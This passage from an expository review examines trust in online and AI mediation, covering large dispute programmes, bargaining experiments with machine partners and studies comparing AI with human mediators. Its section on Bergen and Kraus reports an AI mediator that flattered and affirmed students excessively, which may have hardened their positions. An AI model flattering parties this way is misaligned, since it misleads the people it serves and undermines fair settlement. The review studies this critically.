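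People who consider online mediation in advance worry more. Resolution Systems Institute describes simulated sessions in which participants feared that the mediator would miss body language or tone, a problem that gets worse when someone turns the camera off. Distance can also make people guarded for reasons unrelated to the mediator. deDufour, Naylon and Lash point out in *Mediating Parenting Solutions in the Age of Technology* that a mediator has less control online over who may overhear, and that some parents have nowhere private to talk.

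### Programmes that handle disputes at scale

Courts, agencies and companies have put millions of disputes through online systems, and supporters sometimes cite the results as proof that people trust these systems. Exon and Lee explain that Ebner separates four kinds of trust that could be involved. Customers may trust a marketplace more because it offers a way to settle disputes. Users may trust the system to work properly. People who communicate through it may come to trust one another. And users may trust what it produces, such as a figure from software that compares two secret bids. Only the third kind, trust in another person, bears directly on whether Dana would confide in a mediator she had never met in person.

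The programmes also differ in who does the mediating, and in what happens when one side does not respond.

| Programme | Who mediates | If one side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | Mostly software | eBay can refund the buyer itself |
| EU consumer platform (closed) | An outside dispute body, if both sides accept one | The complaint lapsed |
| Rechtwijzer, Netherlands (closed) | The couple, with a human mediator at extra cost | The couple needed lawyers or a court |
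| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | Tribunal staff, mostly by phone or in writing | The tribunal can decide without that side |
| Small claims, Utah | A trained facilitator in a text chat | The court can rule for the other side by default |
| Small claims, England and Wales | A court mediator by telephone | The court can penalise that side |
| EEOC, United States | An agency mediator by video | The agency can investigate the complaint |

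eBay has the largest numbers. By 2014 its system was handling more than 90% of 60 million disputes a year with no human involved, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024). Most of these were complaints that a parcel had not arrived or did not match its description, where tracking records can often settle the facts. Colin Rule, who had run eBay's dispute system, reported in 2012 that buyers who used it went on to buy more on the site, even when they lost, unless the case had dragged on for more than about six weeks. This is good evidence that a quick process builds trust in a marketplace. It says little about mediators, since hardly any buyer dealt with one.

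The European Union built a platform for similar complaints, but it lacked eBay's power over sellers. Shoppers could file a complaint, but the trader had to agree before a dispute body could take it on. Millions of people visited the site each year. According to the European Commission, traders responded positively to only about 2% of complaints, which left some 200 cases a year across the EU. The EU closed the platform in July 2025. Few shoppers ever reached a mediator, so the platform's failure had almost nothing to do with whether they would have trusted one.

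Rechtwijzer, a Dutch website for separating couples, went as far as helping them agree. The Dutch Legal Aid Board developed it with HiiL, a justice institute in The Hague, and the American software company Modria. Each partner answered questions about children, money and housing, and the site guided them towards a plan. A neutral lawyer checked the plan, and the couple could pay for a mediator if they got stuck. Users generally rated the site well, but too few couples chose it to cover its costs, and it closed in 2017. Couples who sign up together for a do-it-yourself divorce probably trust each other more than most, so angrier couples might not rate it as well.

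British Columbia avoided the problem of getting people to use its online system by making it compulsory. Its Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, decides most condominium disputes and small claims of up to $5,000. The parties first try to negotiate online. A staff member then helps them look for an agreement, and if they fail, a tribunal member makes a binding decision. The tribunal surveys its users on whether it treated them fairly and whether they would recommend it, and most answer favourably. But people who lost by default because they never replied to the claim are unlikely to fill in the survey. Those who settle also know that they would otherwise face a decision they cannot control, so a settlement may show only that they preferred certainty.

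Defaults matter even more in American courts. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits, in the places it had data for, ended in a default judgment because the defendant did not respond. In 2018, Utah began a small-claims pilot in which both sides negotiate by text chat with help from a trained facilitator. Defendants who do not register in time risk losing automatically. The National Center for State Courts evaluated the pilot in 2020, looking mainly at case outcomes. Defendants who ignore the summons never talk to the facilitator, so their absence does not show distrust. An estimate of trust in online mediation would be too low if it counted these cases as failures and too high if it left them out.

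### Why settlement rates mislead

Small claims mediation in England and Wales shows how much settlement rates depend on who takes part. *Preparing for the requirement to mediate in small claims* (Rand and Kane, 2024) describes a free telephone session with a trained mediator, available since 2007 to people with claims under £10,000. The mediator speaks to each side separately, as in a private caucus. The telephone format has changed little since then, but the rules on attendance have changed.

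At first, both sides had to opt in to mediation. In May 2021 HMCTS, the courts service, began testing a system that gave some claimants and defendants an appointment unless they opted out. Since 2024 the parties have had to attend, the justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament (*Small Claims*, 2026).

*Small Claims Mediation MoJ statistical data*, a consumer forum post by Nellymoser, reproduces Ministry of Justice figures that put the settlement rate at 50% in April 2024, just before the change. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes ministers' answers, has the figures for August 2024 to August 2025. Courts referred 81,206 cases, 56,268 mediations took place and 19,536 settled, which is 35% of the mediations and 24% of the referrals.

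The most likely explanation for the drop is not a loss of trust in the telephone but a selection effect, which arises when the people who choose something differ from those who don't. People who volunteer for mediation are already willing to compromise. Suppose that half of the later mediations involved people who would have volunteered anyway, and that 50% of these still settled. If only 20% of the other half settled, the overall rate would fall to 35%, even with a mediator who was as good and as trusted as before.

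Other things changed too. The service had to handle many more cases, possibly with newer mediators. A single month is also an unreliable baseline. The ministry had expected a settlement rate between 15% and 55%, which shows how hard it was to predict the rate under compulsory attendance. The 31% of referred cases in which no mediation took place are even harder to interpret, because some parties may have paid beforehand, forgotten to attend or not wanted to deal with a mediator.

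The same effect can make online mediation look better than mediation in person. If parties choose the channel, those with simple disputes, good internet connections and a tolerable relationship may pick video, while those with bitter or complicated disputes meet in person. Only random assignment, as in the Washington trial, prevents this. That trial found a lower settlement rate for video, while the surveys of employment attorneys and EEOC users, who were not randomly assigned, found little difference or a preference for video. The disputes were also very different, so the contrast cannot be attributed to study method alone.

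Settlement rates can change even when the mediators and the channel stay the same. The University of Strathclyde's *Mediation in Civil Cases* describes a clinic that mediates small claims in Scotland. The clinic moved online during the pandemic, which let it reach half of the country's courts, and by 2024 it covered 35 of 39. In its first year or two in a new area, relatively few people use it and relatively few cases settle. Judges, court staff and local lawyers probably need time to learn what the service does before they recommend it confidently. If so, a party's trust in an online mediator starts with the person who referred them.

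## Do people bargain differently when the other side is a machine?

People who type to an online mediator usually still believe that a person is reading. Most research on what changes without that belief comes from bargaining games in which the machine is an opponent competing for a share of the money. Like the games about meeting in person, these are only indirect evidence about mediators, but they vary whether the other party is human, which the studies of online mediators did not.

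### A human player under an AI label

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put people in groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds, and analysed the play of 2,234 of them. The screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and participants didn't know which label the others saw for them. A difference in earnings therefore has to come from how people reacted to the label.

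Players made offers by clicking on a grid of possible ways to split the points, and they could not talk. Any two of them could close a deal by staying on the same split for ten seconds, and a player outside the deal earned nothing. The points lost value every second and were worthless after two minutes.

In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned 72.5 pence a round and those with the Human label 87.9 pence, a gap of about 18%. Others might have left the AI players out of deals, or let them in on worse terms. Average earnings are the share of rounds in which a player joins the deal, multiplied by the average payoff for joining:

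- Human label: 88.2% × 99.6p ≈ 87.8p
- AI label: 83.5% × 87.3p ≈ 72.9p

Godazgar and colleagues divided the 15p gap between the two explanations by changing one factor at a time and holding the other at its average. The difference in how often players joined a deal (4.7 percentage points × 93.5p) accounts for 4.4p, or 29% of the gap. Worse terms (12.3p × 85.9%) account for the other 10.6p, or 71%, so a safeguard that only checked who took part in a deal would miss most of the AI players' disadvantage. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, by contrast, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out.

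AI-labelled players got worse terms from the opening offers onward. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The gap in earnings persisted in deals that all three players accepted, and it showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. It was almost twice as large in groups with two Human labels and one AI label as in groups with two AI labels and one Human label.

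About a third of the people who joined a group dropped out or failed a check, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether the AI-labelled players left more often. All participants were in the United States. The ban on talking matters most for mediation, because mediators work almost entirely by talking.

### Why might people offer a machine less?

At least three explanations fit these results. Players may make low offers strategically because they think a program will accept them or will not retaliate. They may give a machine lower moral standing, counting its earnings for less because they think it has no use for money. They may also feel less guilt about taking advantage of a machine, even if they would call the split unfair. The last two explanations overlap, because people mostly feel guilty towards those whose interests they think count.

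Godazgar and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Economists can rule out expected behaviour as an explanation by using the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say, so there is no response to predict.

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, used this game and another in which the decision-maker also had the last word. Participants repeatedly chose between two splits, one better for themselves and one better for their partner. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the instructions varied who would receive the machine's earnings.

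| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine keeps them | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Participants' generosity depended heavily on whether a person would benefit, which suggests that moral standing matters. They disliked earning less than a machine as much as they disliked earning less than a person, but earning more bothered them only when a person lost out. When they were ahead of a human partner, they would give up about 53p to raise that partner's earnings by £1. They would give up about 31p for a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing when no person benefited.

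Some participants also seem to have believed what suited them. Among those given no information about who received the machine's money, 42% thought nobody did. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 other people who had no money at stake, and only 18% thought so. This makes earlier research harder to interpret, since 132 of the 160 studies they reviewed had also left participants to guess where the money went.

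The idea that people feel less guilt towards machines predates language models. *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reported experiments with simpler computer agents, in which people envied machines about as much as they envied humans but felt much less guilt towards them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had just taken advantage of a cooperative AI player. On a scale from zero to six, Americans rated their guilt at 0.7 on average and Japanese participants at 2.5. Participants already knew what the AI had done, so they were not reacting to a guess about its behaviour. The difference between the countries suggests that people learn how to feel about machines, and that these feelings could change.

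Machines can also display emotions. In 2011 de Melo, Gratch and Peter Carnevale reported that people who knew their opponent was a computer still conceded more when it expressed anger than when it expressed happiness, whether in words or through facial expressions. This may be because an angry opponent seems more likely to walk away. Lee, Lucas and Gratch (2021) found that, after a negotiation, people gave moral standing only to agents they thought capable of emotion.

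### Bargaining with a language model

The computer opponents in the older experiments mostly followed fixed scripts. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain live with either another person or GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. The first player proposed a split of 100 points. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer. If the first player refused that, they made a final offer. Each refusal cut the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

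Two players who cared only about money would reason backwards from the end. The first player could claim all 100 points in the last stage, which would be worth 36 after two cuts. In the middle stage, the second player must offer 60 points to match that (60 × 0.6 = 36) and would keep 40, worth 16 to them after one cut. An opening offer of 16 should therefore be enough. People offered the AI an average of 38.2 points, slightly less than the 41.7 they offered a human but still far more than pure self-interest would predict.

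Whether an offer came from a human or the AI made no detectable difference to how people responded. They accepted 85% of offers below 50 points from humans and 86% of those from the AI. Earlier studies had mixed results. In Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues' *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), people mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike in the ultimatum game, where one player makes a single offer and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Fu and colleagues report that in a study by Borthakur and colleagues, people rejected low offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from a human.

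In a further group, the AI's earnings could determine what another participant was paid. People in this group accepted 98% of the AI's low offers, but they did not offer it significantly more themselves. This may be because people base their offers on what they expect the other side to accept, but base their refusals on whom they would hurt. The evidence for this explanation is thin because each group had only 26 people. Some participants may also have accepted low offers because they were confused about their own interests, since the researchers told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

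Low offers to a language model may even be sensible. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in the same trading game. The models made cautious proposals and accepted most offers, though overall results could be similar even when the bargaining had gone very differently. In a study of supply negotiations reviewed by Fu and colleagues, however, Chen and Huang (2026) found that language models selling to human retailers usually did about as well as people would. The models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers.

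### When the label makes little difference

People sometimes cooperate with a machine as readily as with a person. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner. Some partners were human and others were language models openly identified as machines. The researchers instructed some models to be selfish, some to be purely cooperative and some to be fair, which meant weighing the common good while slightly favouring themselves.

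People cooperated with the fair models about as often as with other people, but less often with the selfish or cooperative models. The fair models sometimes broke their promises, while the cooperative ones always kept theirs. The best predictor of whether someone cooperated was how much they thought other participants were cooperating.

The comparison does not prove that the machine label stopped mattering. No human partner followed the same instructions as the models, so people might also have taken advantage of a human who always cooperated. The fair models also reached agreements to cooperate more often than human pairs did, and their good behaviour may have offset a remaining prejudice against machines.

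In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) labelled the same bot as either human or AI. Three people and the bot each had 100 tokens per round and could put any number into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. The label made no detectable difference to how much the 236 participants contributed, and a statistical test indicated that any effect was smaller than five tokens.

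Participants in this game saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had given, and they could not reward or punish it without doing the same to the people in the group. Godazgar's players, by contrast, could assign each opponent a different number of points. Parties to a mediation would also know which messages came from the mediator, so the anonymity that may have hidden the label's effect here would be absent.

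Dealing with a machine may also affect generosity and trust differently. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that did the job equally well. People were less generous and helpful towards machines, by about 0.65 standard deviations. In tasks where they had to take a risk on their partner, the difference was practically zero, at 0.02. People reported slightly less trust in machines, but the evidence for this was ambiguous. People facing an opponent were more satisfied when it was a machine.

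Trust depends on what a person expects the other side to do, while generosity depends on how much they care about its welfare, so someone can think a machine is reliable and still not care what it earns. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, so most of the studies they found tested machines older than today's language models.

### Sending a machine to bargain for you

Companies already use AI to negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, has AI agents negotiate terms with some of its suppliers. If Dana sent software to bargain with Reyes over her deposit, and he treated it worse than he would treat a person, she would be the one to lose money.

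Godazgar and colleagues told half of their groups that an AI player might be acting for a human who had delegated the decisions. In these groups, AI-labelled players earned 14.8p less per round than the others, compared with 16.0p less in groups told that the AI acted independently. The difference between those gaps could be due to chance, though the experiment could not quite rule out a modest benefit from describing the AI as a delegate.

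That is surprising, because people were much more generous when von Schenk's machines earned money for a person. The explanation may be that Godazgar's players were competing for points and needed to predict what the others would accept. If they thought an AI would settle for less, they had a reason to offer it less, no matter who owned it. The instructions also said only that other players "might have" delegated, and some people may not have taken that seriously.

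Delegating a negotiation can also change what the delegator will accept. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, which also predates negotiation by language models, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2017) offered 145 people two or three of 20 lottery tickets, with the proposer keeping the rest. People who dealt with the proposer directly accepted 53% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had to decide beforehand which offers a computer agent should accept for them. The rate was 38% for those who gave the same instructions to another person, so the cause was probably the need to set rules in advance. De Melo and colleagues suggest that considering every possible offer leads people to think about what would be fair.

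Firmer instructions can protect a party from a bad deal but can also produce more impasses. In half of the games, a refusal left both players with nothing. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reported fairer decisions in negotiations as well. A language model delegate with a vague instruction to get a good deal may be less firm. It has to make most of the decisions itself, and the models in the trading game tended to accept what they were offered.

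### Putting the machine in the middle

An AI mediator takes no share of a settlement, so any money Dana gives up goes to Reyes. Von Schenk's participants were slightly less generous when their nominal partner in the game was a machine, even though a person would benefit. A similar effect in mediation would probably be small, because Dana would know that she was dealing with Reyes.

Reduced guilt could matter more, because parties can lie to a mediator. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, cite research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. Suppose Dana would accept $1,000 and Reyes would pay up to $1,300. If Dana tells the mediator she will not go below $1,500, it will find no overlap between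 their limits, even though a deal was possible. People bluff to human mediators too, and those who lie more readily to a computer may also tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a person.

People's expectations about machines could help an AI mediator when it proposes a figure. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Shen and Jin (2024) in which people imagined haggling over a purchase. Participants moved their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. A party who thinks this way might take an AI mediator's figure more seriously, even when it is wrong.

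None of these games tested whether people would confide a secret to a machine, and ratings of trustworthiness may be a poor substitute for such a test. Wang's participants rated the fair and the cooperative models as more trustworthy than human partners, yet they broke promises to the models more often than to people. Dana could rate an AI mediator as trustworthy and still lie to it about the lowest sum she would accept.

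## How well do AI mediators do against human ones?

A few experiments have compared language models with human mediators. Most measured how well the model mediated, not how much people trusted it. Ability is part of trustworthiness, but parties may not confide in a mediator just because it writes good messages.

### A live dispute over a basketball jersey

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 people recruited online played a seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The seller refused a refund, thinking the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They could negotiate the refund (none, partial or full), the two reviews and apologies.

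Each seller divided 100 points among four goals: avoiding a refund, getting the buyer's review removed, keeping the seller's own review up and receiving an apology. A deal earned the points for each goal it met, with half the refund points for a partial refund. Walking away earned nothing. On average, sellers put about 39 points on avoiding a refund, 30 on removing the buyer's review, 16 on keeping their own review and 15 on an apology. The researchers gave the buyer 57 points for a refund, 16 for getting the seller's review removed, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review and 13 for an apology.

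Under these numbers, both sides can gain from a deal, and a good mediator should notice this. If the seller refuses a refund, nobody apologises, and both reviews stay up, then the buyer scores 14 and the average seller about 55. If the seller gives a partial refund and the buyer deletes the bad review in return, the buyer scores 28.5 and the seller about 65. Both do better because the refund matters more to the buyer and the buyer's review matters more to the seller.

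The two sides typed in turn. After eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a novice recruited online and some had an AI. The AI mediator used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to decide when to step in and the larger, slower GPT-5 to write its messages. The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to consider intervening over insults, deadlock, misunderstandings or unreasonable demands, or when someone asked for help.

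Both kinds of mediator could also see how many points each side had put on each goal, so nobody had to confide in the mediator. The experiment therefore could not test disclosure, the first of the three acts of reliance.

| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58% |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = .53). With so few disputes, the results are compatible with an AI impasse rate from about 30 percentage points below the novices' to about 8 points above it. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the AI and no mediator would take roughly 800 disputes in each group. The novices did no better than having no mediator, so they are a low standard for comparison.

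Sellers learned which of the others were AI only in a debrief at the end. Those with an AI mediator first spent a random time in a waiting room, five minutes on average, as if a person were still joining. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an AI's messages when they haven't been told that an AI is writing, but not whether they would have trusted a mediator they knew to be a machine. Testing that requires experiments that vary only whether the mediator is labeled as AI or human.

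The buyer was always an AI too, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, because Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator and many human buyers never get angry. When people play both roles in this scenario, about one dispute in five ends in impasse. Here, more than half of the disputes without a mediator did, so the AI buyer seems to have been much harder to settle with than a typical person. It may also have responded to another model's suggestions differently than a human buyer would.

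### Calmer sellers and more concrete proposals

The AI mediator did stand out in how sellers' emotions changed during the conversation. Hale and Gratch had another model, GPT-4.1, score the emotions in every message, and they compared the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. With the AI mediator, the average score for negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one, but it did not fall significantly with the novices. To check whether negative emotion fades without a mediator, the researchers also marked the points in the unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in, and found no significant drop there either.

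Those scores are only partly reliable. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings matched the model's moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all for fear (0.03) and only a little for sadness (0.10). The difference between the three groups in anger alone fell just short of statistical significance.

The AI and the novices differed most clearly in their proposals. The mediator could speak after each message from a disputant, and the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the novices. One novice told the parties that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises", without saying which. In a similar position, the AI offered two packages. In one, the buyer would apologise and the seller would remove the review and give 20% store credit. In the other, the buyer would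 return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping.

Sellers whose priorities differed most from the buyer's, and who therefore had the most to gain from a trade, scored more points with the AI than with a novice. The two sides' combined points showed the same pattern, but it narrowly missed significance (p = .056). Hale and Gratch suggest that the trade-offs may explain the gain, though they did not test this.

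They also note that a mediator who keeps suggesting solutions is closer to evaluative than facilitative, whereas Welsh and Schneider advised starting facilitatively. The AI sent about seven messages per dispute and seldom held back its suggestions. If a mediator proposed $1,300 to Dana and Reyes in its opening message, the figure might be right, but the mediator might still seem not to have listened.

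Other work also suggests that language models may talk too much. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared human and AI attempts to calm online flame wars. The AI's messages were much longer and harder to read, but also less confrontational. The humans asked more questions and addressed people more directly as "you".

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), Liu, Kuo and colleagues tested two AI facilitators in text conversations among groups of three. One followed detailed instructions that experts had written for each task. The other followed general rules that a language model had derived from recordings of earlier groups and their feedback. The facilitator with general rules spoke about 25% less often, and its groups reported less friction and more comfort in speaking. The two versions ran with different groups at different times, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.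 It still suggests that frequent interventions by an AI mediator often come from its instructions and are fairly easy to change.

### Which interventions do observers prefer?

Testing a mediator in live disputes is expensive, so some researchers have asked outsiders to judge single interventions instead. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reports a test on recorded jersey disputes. Novices recruited online read the disputes message by message and chose when to step in and what to say, as did GPT-4. Another 106 people then each read one dispute and compared the two interventions without knowing which came from the AI. Of these, 71 preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the novice's. They also thought the AI had timed its intervention better and was more likely to bring about a settlement.

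GPT-4 also seemed to recognise when a dispute was going badly. Across 1,782 disputes, it rated the need for intervention from only the conversation before each rating. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled.

Hale and colleagues ran 98 live disputes with novice human mediators and afterwards examined what a model would have done at each point. When the novice had intervened at similar moments to the model, 11% of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that was not quite significant. The researchers concluded that acting more like the model leads to better outcomes. But a friendly dispute in which the novice did not intervene and the model would not have either also counts as close agreement, and friendly disputes usually settle, so the mediators may not have caused the lower impasse rate.

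An earlier study, *Robots in the Middle* (2024) by Tan, Westermann and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with human mediators on 50 made-up disputes of four messages each. The paper's co-authors acted as the human mediators, and neither they nor the evaluators had any mediation experience. Evaluators who did not know which messages were GPT-4o's rated them as good as or better than the humans' in 84% of the disputes.

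Evaluators preferred the AI's choice of intervention, such as calming people down or proposing a solution, in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and saw no difference in nine. The often-quoted figure of 62% in the AI's favour includes the ties. The AI's advantage was mostly in wording. The human mediators sometimes took sides, as when one told a party that keeping a photo online was illegal and that they must delete it.

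Raters in these studies had nothing at stake. A rater can admire a tactful message to Reyes without having to decide, as she does, whether to tell its writer the lowest sum she would accept. Raters also saw single interventions, but parties come to trust a mediator over a whole session.

### Professional mediators and private preparation

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) ran an experiment with professional mediators and asked about trust. They studied pre-mediation, the private talk in which a mediator helps one party prepare to meet the other side. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% of those in civil cases and 61% in family cases had no substantive talk with the parties before the session, so an AI would often be doing work that would otherwise go undone.

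Thirty-eight students each imagined sharing a flat with two other people and having to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. Each spent eight to ten minutes preparing with either a professional mediator or an AI. The AI had instructions to introduce itself as the student's mediator without mentioning that it was an AI, but to admit it if asked. One module estimated what the student cared about, another held the conversation, and a "critic" checked each message before the student saw it. Afterwards, the AI wrote a report for a human mediator.

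On a five-point scale, students' trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professional human mediators. Both gains are statistically significant and almost the same size. The AI also guessed students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly only in the group that had talked to a professional.

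The groups were too small for their nearly equal gains to show that the mediators were equally trusted, and they may have been even smaller than they appear. The average of 20 whole-number answers from one to five must be a multiple of 0.05, so it cannot be 3.47. The averages reported for the AI group all fit 15 answers, and those for the human group all fit 11, which suggests that some students' answers are missing. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, far larger than the gap between typing and meeting in person in the Tilburg study.

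The students also had little to confide. Their roommates were fictional and would never see what they said, and no negotiation followed. The trust they reported was probably closer to a first impression than to a willingness to be vulnerable.

### An AI that agrees too much

Bergen and Kraus found that about 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed the student, for example by praising an idea or calling a preference reasonable, compared with 18.9% of the professionals' messages. Students commented that the AI was too positive. This tendency to agree and flatter, known as sycophancy, can also give parties a reason to doubt what a mediator says.

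The praise may also have hardened the students' positions. Students rated how important each issue was to them before and after the conversation. On average, the ratings rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the professionals. Bergen and Kraus interpret a rise as entrenchment and a fall as flexibility. That is plausible, but a student who thinks carefully about quiet hours might also discover that they matter more than expected, which would help in the negotiation. The experiment also does not show that the praise caused the rise, since the AI and the professionals differed in many other ways.

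If the AI does harden positions, it could do twice the damage in a real mediation, where it talks to both sides. If it told Dana in private that wanting her full deposit back is entirely reasonable, and told Reyes the same about his refusal to pay, each would enter the joint session expecting more than before. But in Poitras's Quebec study, trust after the private sessions was closely linked to empathy, so a mediator has to sound sympathetic without endorsing what the party demands.

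For a second study with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the AI's instructions, telling it to praise less, challenge vague answers, ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently and make students consider how likely their plan was to work. They also made the critic stricter, and it stepped in on 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. Affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate. The instructions made most of the difference, because a critic that checks messages one at a time can approve each compliment even when there are too many overall.

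Trust rose less this time, from 3.00 to 3.41, and the rise was not significant. Bergen and Kraus suspect that people who are used to flattering chatbots may warm less to one that pushes back. The study was too small to confirm this, and the difference between the two studies' gains could easily be due to chance. Bergen and Kraus did not report how the importance ratings changed in the second study, so it is unclear whether praising students less made them more flexible, as intended.

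### Confiding in an AI after the deal

The experiment that came closest to a real caucus was Yang and Nyarko's (2026) *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. A geography teacher had bought the address by mistake, and a small business owner wanted it. In half of the experiment, a language model stepped in once a pair had struck a deal. It interviewed each side privately about its interests, then proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

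The timing matters because it reduces the risk of confiding. Before the price is fixed, a buyer who needs the address urgently has to hide her deadline, or the seller will charge more. Afterwards, she can admit to it safely because she can keep the signed deal, and the seller may want a quick sale too. The economist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure, called a post-settlement settlement, in 1985.

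Among pairs offered a revised deal by the language model, 87% adopted it. They were more satisfied with the final agreement than the pairs who had no second round, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which people almost never thought of themselves. In an earlier study of software for the same purpose, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software required people to reopen the negotiation themselves, while the language model drafted the new deal and pairs only had to accept or reject it.

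This experiment is good evidence that people will accept an AI go-between's proposal when they lose nothing by refusing. It is weaker evidence that they would confide in one. The participants' secrets came from the researchers' instructions, which they could copy and paste into the interview, and their bonuses did not depend on beating the other side. The experiment had no human go-between for comparison, and no one in it was angry, as Dana and Reyes are. Dana might tell a mediator about her Friday deadline once Reyes has signed, but that would be too late to help settle the dispute.

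### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* is the best-known comparison between an AI and human mediators, and it concerned political disagreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups to endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In their experiments, 5,734 people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

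Group members never speak to each other, so the system works like a mediator who only holds caucuses:

1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. Members rank the leading statements and privately criticise the winner.
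5. The system writes revised statements in light of the criticisms, and members rank those too.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six, picking one member of each group at random to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus whenever the group liked theirs best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Unlike in Hale and Gratch's test, they knew from their instructions that an algorithm generated group statements. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though not fairer as summaries.

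The process also brought groups closer together. The gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other widened by about eight percentage points as people moved towards a common position. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Views converged to a similar extent when a human mediator's statement had won, so the caucus procedure, rather than the AI, may account for much of the effect.

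Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argued in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who sit alone and write to a machine are not deliberating, because they never face each other's anger or have to answer each other's arguments. He thinks democratic work happens through that friction. He also pointed out that nobody had measured whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and he worried that people who see an AI as neutral would examine its statements less critically.

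Tessler and colleagues had already conceded some of this in their paper, which says that the method may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships, and that any real use should be part of a larger process with balanced participants. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), responds with surveys in which most participants said they had influenced the outcome and almost none felt pushed towards a view. The essay also cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which people rated discussions run by an automated moderator as highly as those run by humans. Neither finding shows trust among participants, so that part of the objection stands.

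How much it matters for mediation depends on the parties. Dana is moving out and never has to speak to Reyes again, so a written agreement may be all she wants. Separating parents will have to deal with each other for years, and an agreement that leaves them as hostile as before may not last.

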